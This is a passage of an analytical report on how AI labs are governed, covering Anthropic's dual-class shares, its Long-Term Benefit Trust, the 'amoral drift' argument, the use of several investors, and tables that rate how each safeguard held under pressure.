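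DeepMind's safeguards failed, but its safety record is not obviously worse than that of other labs. Its grade in the Future of Life Institute's index is close to OpenAI's. The failures show that a sole owner's promise gives little protection if the owner no longer wants to keep it. They do not show that Google used its freedom to cut safety research.

Something similar happened at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the sale agreement gave an independent board responsibility for the company's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling there, and the board sued. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School named a 2026 paper on AI companies after the case. According to Fortune, only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic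 have ever had such "mission guardians" with power to override investors, and Fried doubts that OpenAI's restructuring solves the underlying problem.

### Anthropic's share classes

Anthropic used its share structure to separate ownership from voting power. The table draws on Anthropic's October 2026 filing, with added details from Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

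| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
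| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its whole stake to the public, the new owners could vote, but the Class A shares together would still carry only 49.9% of the general vote. A strategic partner can therefore hold shares without a vote and still sell them at the normal price.

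The founders' Class F share also has limits. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. It expires if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. Ordinary shareholders would then have much more say over the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* cites Reuters as reporting that the board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so shareholders couldn't replace all of those directors at once.

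Non-voting stock does not reduce a lab's dependence on its compute suppliers. Anthropic's amended filing lists $895.4 billion of computing commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments falls due in the year from 30 September 2026 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Suppliers also have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner notes that these rights don't show that any supplier has used them to put pressure on Anthropic.

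Google, for example, could tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, as Rijo found in the filing's exhibits. The share sale weakened this influence. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares in November, which counted towards its remaining commitment, and that the chip maker AMD bought $2.5 billion, which counted towards its own. Anthropic no longer has to meet any conditions to get that $12.5 billion.

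### What the trust can do

The trust has a majority on the board only if it fills its seats. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust had filled only three of its four seats in early October 2026, so its appointees made up half of the six sitting directors. Under the charter in force before the share sale, the chief executive broke ties.

According to the filing, the trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. The trust might therefore have to replace directors to stop a release, and the model could launch before it had done so.

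Anthropic's trust may have other powers. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz, reports that the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. According to loops, the earlier charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares.

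The trustees are financially independent, but their expertise varies. In October they were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the group looks like a good governance body, but not an AI safety body.

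The closest thing to a test of the trust came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause. Zinner dates the trust's right to elect four directors to the same month. No objection from the trustees has become public. They may have agreed with the founders that pausing alone would achieve little, so their apparent silence doesn't show that the trust failed.

### Who can change or overrule the trust

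Anthropic announced the trust in 2023 as an experiment, with a failsafe that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. Critics worried that investors might use this power to remove the trust if it cost them money, especially because Amazon and Google owned so much of the company.

In 2024 critics obtained Anthropic's charter from Delaware and found more protection than they had feared. Changing the trust's role in the charter required approval from 75% of the board as well as a shareholder vote. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so any two could block a change. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), an entry on a reference site that uses AI to check its facts, puts the shareholder threshold at 75% of voting power, not counting non-voting preferred stock. Amazon and Google therefore couldn't use non-voting shares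 against the trust. Another entry on Longterm Wiki (2026) reports that the threshold rose to 85% in November 2025. Both before and after that increase, there was another way to change the trust's role, which depended on the founders' shares.

When loops read the September 2026 version of Anthropic's charter, it contained no way for shareholders to override the trust. Any such power would have to be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published, so the charter couldn't settle the matter.

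The rules adopted for the share sale give the founders and employees a larger role. The board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for one designated seat of the trust's four and put that choice to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without cause. KSL reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from stock-exchange rules to put its president, co-founder Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

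That seat could decide who controls the board. The founders' share elects three directors, and the trust chooses three without interference. If employees rejected the trust's candidate for the designated seat, the board could split three to three until the trust found someone they would accept. If the chief executive still breaks ties, the founders would have the advantage. Mowshowitz goes further and concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

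These changes make it harder for investors to control Anthropic, because they can no longer win a general shareholder vote if the founders vote together. They also make costly safety work depend more on what the founders want. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they keep that pledge, each will still have a personal stake of about $4 billion.

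### The "amoral drift" argument

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the tendency of public companies to give up social commitments over time "amoral drift". Suppose a shareholder owns 100 shares worth $100 each, and a bidder who plans to abandon the company's safety policy offers $110 a share. She might give up the extra $1,000 to keep the policy, but her shares almost certainly won't decide the outcome, so she sells, as do others who think the same way. Directors who foresee this may abandon the policy themselves to keep the share price high and avoid a takeover.

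*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against ordinary shareholders but not against the hard-to-replace employees and suppliers to whom they gave large financial stakes. It calls these groups "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will push both labs towards maximising profit. Its main example is Altman's return to OpenAI, when the lab's staff and Microsoft prevailed over directors whom no shareholder could remove.

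It also doubts that anyone would sue the trustees for being too lax. Anthropic's legal advisers say that the trust agreement lets the company and large, long-standing groups of stockholders enforce it. These groups might sue trustees who hurt the company, but they have little reason to sue trustees who allow something unsafe and profitable.

The closest thing to a published defence is *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which those same advisers wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They argue that the trust strengthens a public benefit corporation by choosing a growing number of its directors. In an ordinary company, shareholders could replace directors who put safety first. Anthropic adds that it designed the trust for "key junctures" whose consequences reach far beyond the company, which suggests that the trust shouldn't be judged by everyday commercial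 decisions.

The defenders' answer works well against the threat Hart and Zingales describe. A bidder could buy every Class A share and still not control Anthropic while the founders' share exists. The answer is much weaker against superstakeholders, because a trust that elects directors can't stop engineers from resigning or supply chips if Amazon withholds them. The new employee votes could make the problem worse if staff care mainly about their shares. But Anthropic's employees were one reason some investors thought Amodei couldn't give in to the Pentagon, so staff can also protect a safety commitment.

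Research on companies controlled by foundations, which are common in parts of Europe, gives the defenders some support. The Harvard chapter cites studies in which such companies are fairly profitable and can keep to their mission, especially if the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers. Anthropic meets that condition better than OpenAI, whose two boards overlap. The same research suggests these companies do best when the foundation's directors see themselves as owners. According to the chapter, trustees with one-year terms are unlikely to see themselves that way, though Zinner notes that they can renew those terms without limit.

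Events since the chapter appeared don't settle the argument. OpenAI gave up its profit cap and Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause, as the theory predicts. But Google DeepMind and Meta weakened similar commitments under very different ownership, and Anthropic kept its limits on military use even when doing so threatened its business.

### Several investors instead of one

A lab with several backers can more easily refuse one of them, and Anthropic has done more than OpenAI to spread its dependence. Besides Amazon and Google, its backers include Microsoft and Nvidia, which committed $5 billion and $10 billion respectively in late 2025 (Nolan, 2026). Five of the seven companies that bought Class N shares in November already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

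The best evidence that having several backers helps limit one investor's control comes from OpenAI, where Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights as OpenAI found other backers. Drug companies likewise had less control over publication when they paid for only part of a trial.

Having several investors protects a lab best when their interests differ, and helps little against a demand they all share. If Microsoft objects to a deal with one of its competitors, another cloud company may support the deal. But if Amazon, Google and Microsoft all earn fees from selling Claude, all three lose money when Anthropic delays a model.

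Scarce computing capacity also limits what a lab gains from having several suppliers. If a lab lost a supplier that provided 40% of its computing, and the others could quickly replace a quarter of that, the lab would still be short 30% of its total capacity. Many of the same companies also own parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a lab that falls out with one backer may have few independent alternatives.

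### Safeguards that labs could borrow from research contracts

Some of the safeguards in medical and environmental research have partial equivalents in AI.

| Safeguard in research | AI equivalent | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' right to publish | Outside testers or safety staff may publish results without approval | A 2025 California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, but they choose the wording and may remove trade secrets |
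| Access to all the data | Outside evaluators work inside the lab | Anthropic is willing to host them, by Mowshowitz's reading of its filing |
| Pre-registration | A public record of planned tests and the scores that would delay a release | Labs publish general safety policies, which they can rewrite |
| An independent body between funder and researcher | A body with guaranteed funding and access to unreleased models | Labs give grants to outside researchers, but these rarely guarantee access |
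| Funding committed for years | A contractual share of computing power for safety research | OpenAI promised 20% in 2023, but its safety team had no way to enforce this |

An investment agreement could fairly easily guarantee the lab's right to publish safety results. The investor could have 30 days to point out trade secrets but no power to block publication of anything else. Outside testers would need the same right in their own contracts, because the lab may want to hide a bad result as much as its investor does.

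Agreements could also protect time for safety testing by extending the deadline for a milestone payment by as many days as the testing delays the lab. The lab would still lose revenue during the delay, but it would not lose the payment too. An outside evaluator would have to confirm that the delay was for safety, or the lab could use the clause to excuse ordinary lateness. No AI lab is publicly known to have either term in an investment agreement.

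### How each safeguard held

A safeguard "held under pressure" if someone with power over the lab wanted to weaken it and did not succeed. It is untested if nobody is known to have used or seriously challenged it.

| Safeguard | Who can change it | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap | OpenAI and its investors | Ordinary shares replaced it in 2025 | Removed by negotiation |
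| OpenAI directors' power to dismiss the chief executive | The nonprofit's board | The board reversed its decision after five days | Failed |
| Nonprofit control of OpenAI | OpenAI, subject to the attorneys general | OpenAI dropped its plan to end it | Held under pressure |
| AGI clause | OpenAI and Microsoft | They weakened it in stages up to April 2026 | Removed by negotiation |
| Safety commitments to the attorneys general | OpenAI, at the risk of legal action | No known order to halt a release | Untested |
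| DeepMind's ethics board | Google | No published members or decisions | Failed |
| Legal autonomy for DeepMind | Google | Talks ended in 2021 | Failed; Google never granted it |
| Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares | Founders, with other approvals | No known attempt by a partner to gain votes | Untested |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Founders and employees together, by Mowshowitz's reading | No known conflict with founders or investors | Untested |
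| Founders' Class F share | Expires once too few founders remain | In force only since November 2026 | Untested |
| Several competing investors | The lab, within its existing contracts | OpenAI loosened Microsoft's exclusive rights | Held on commercial terms; untested on safety |
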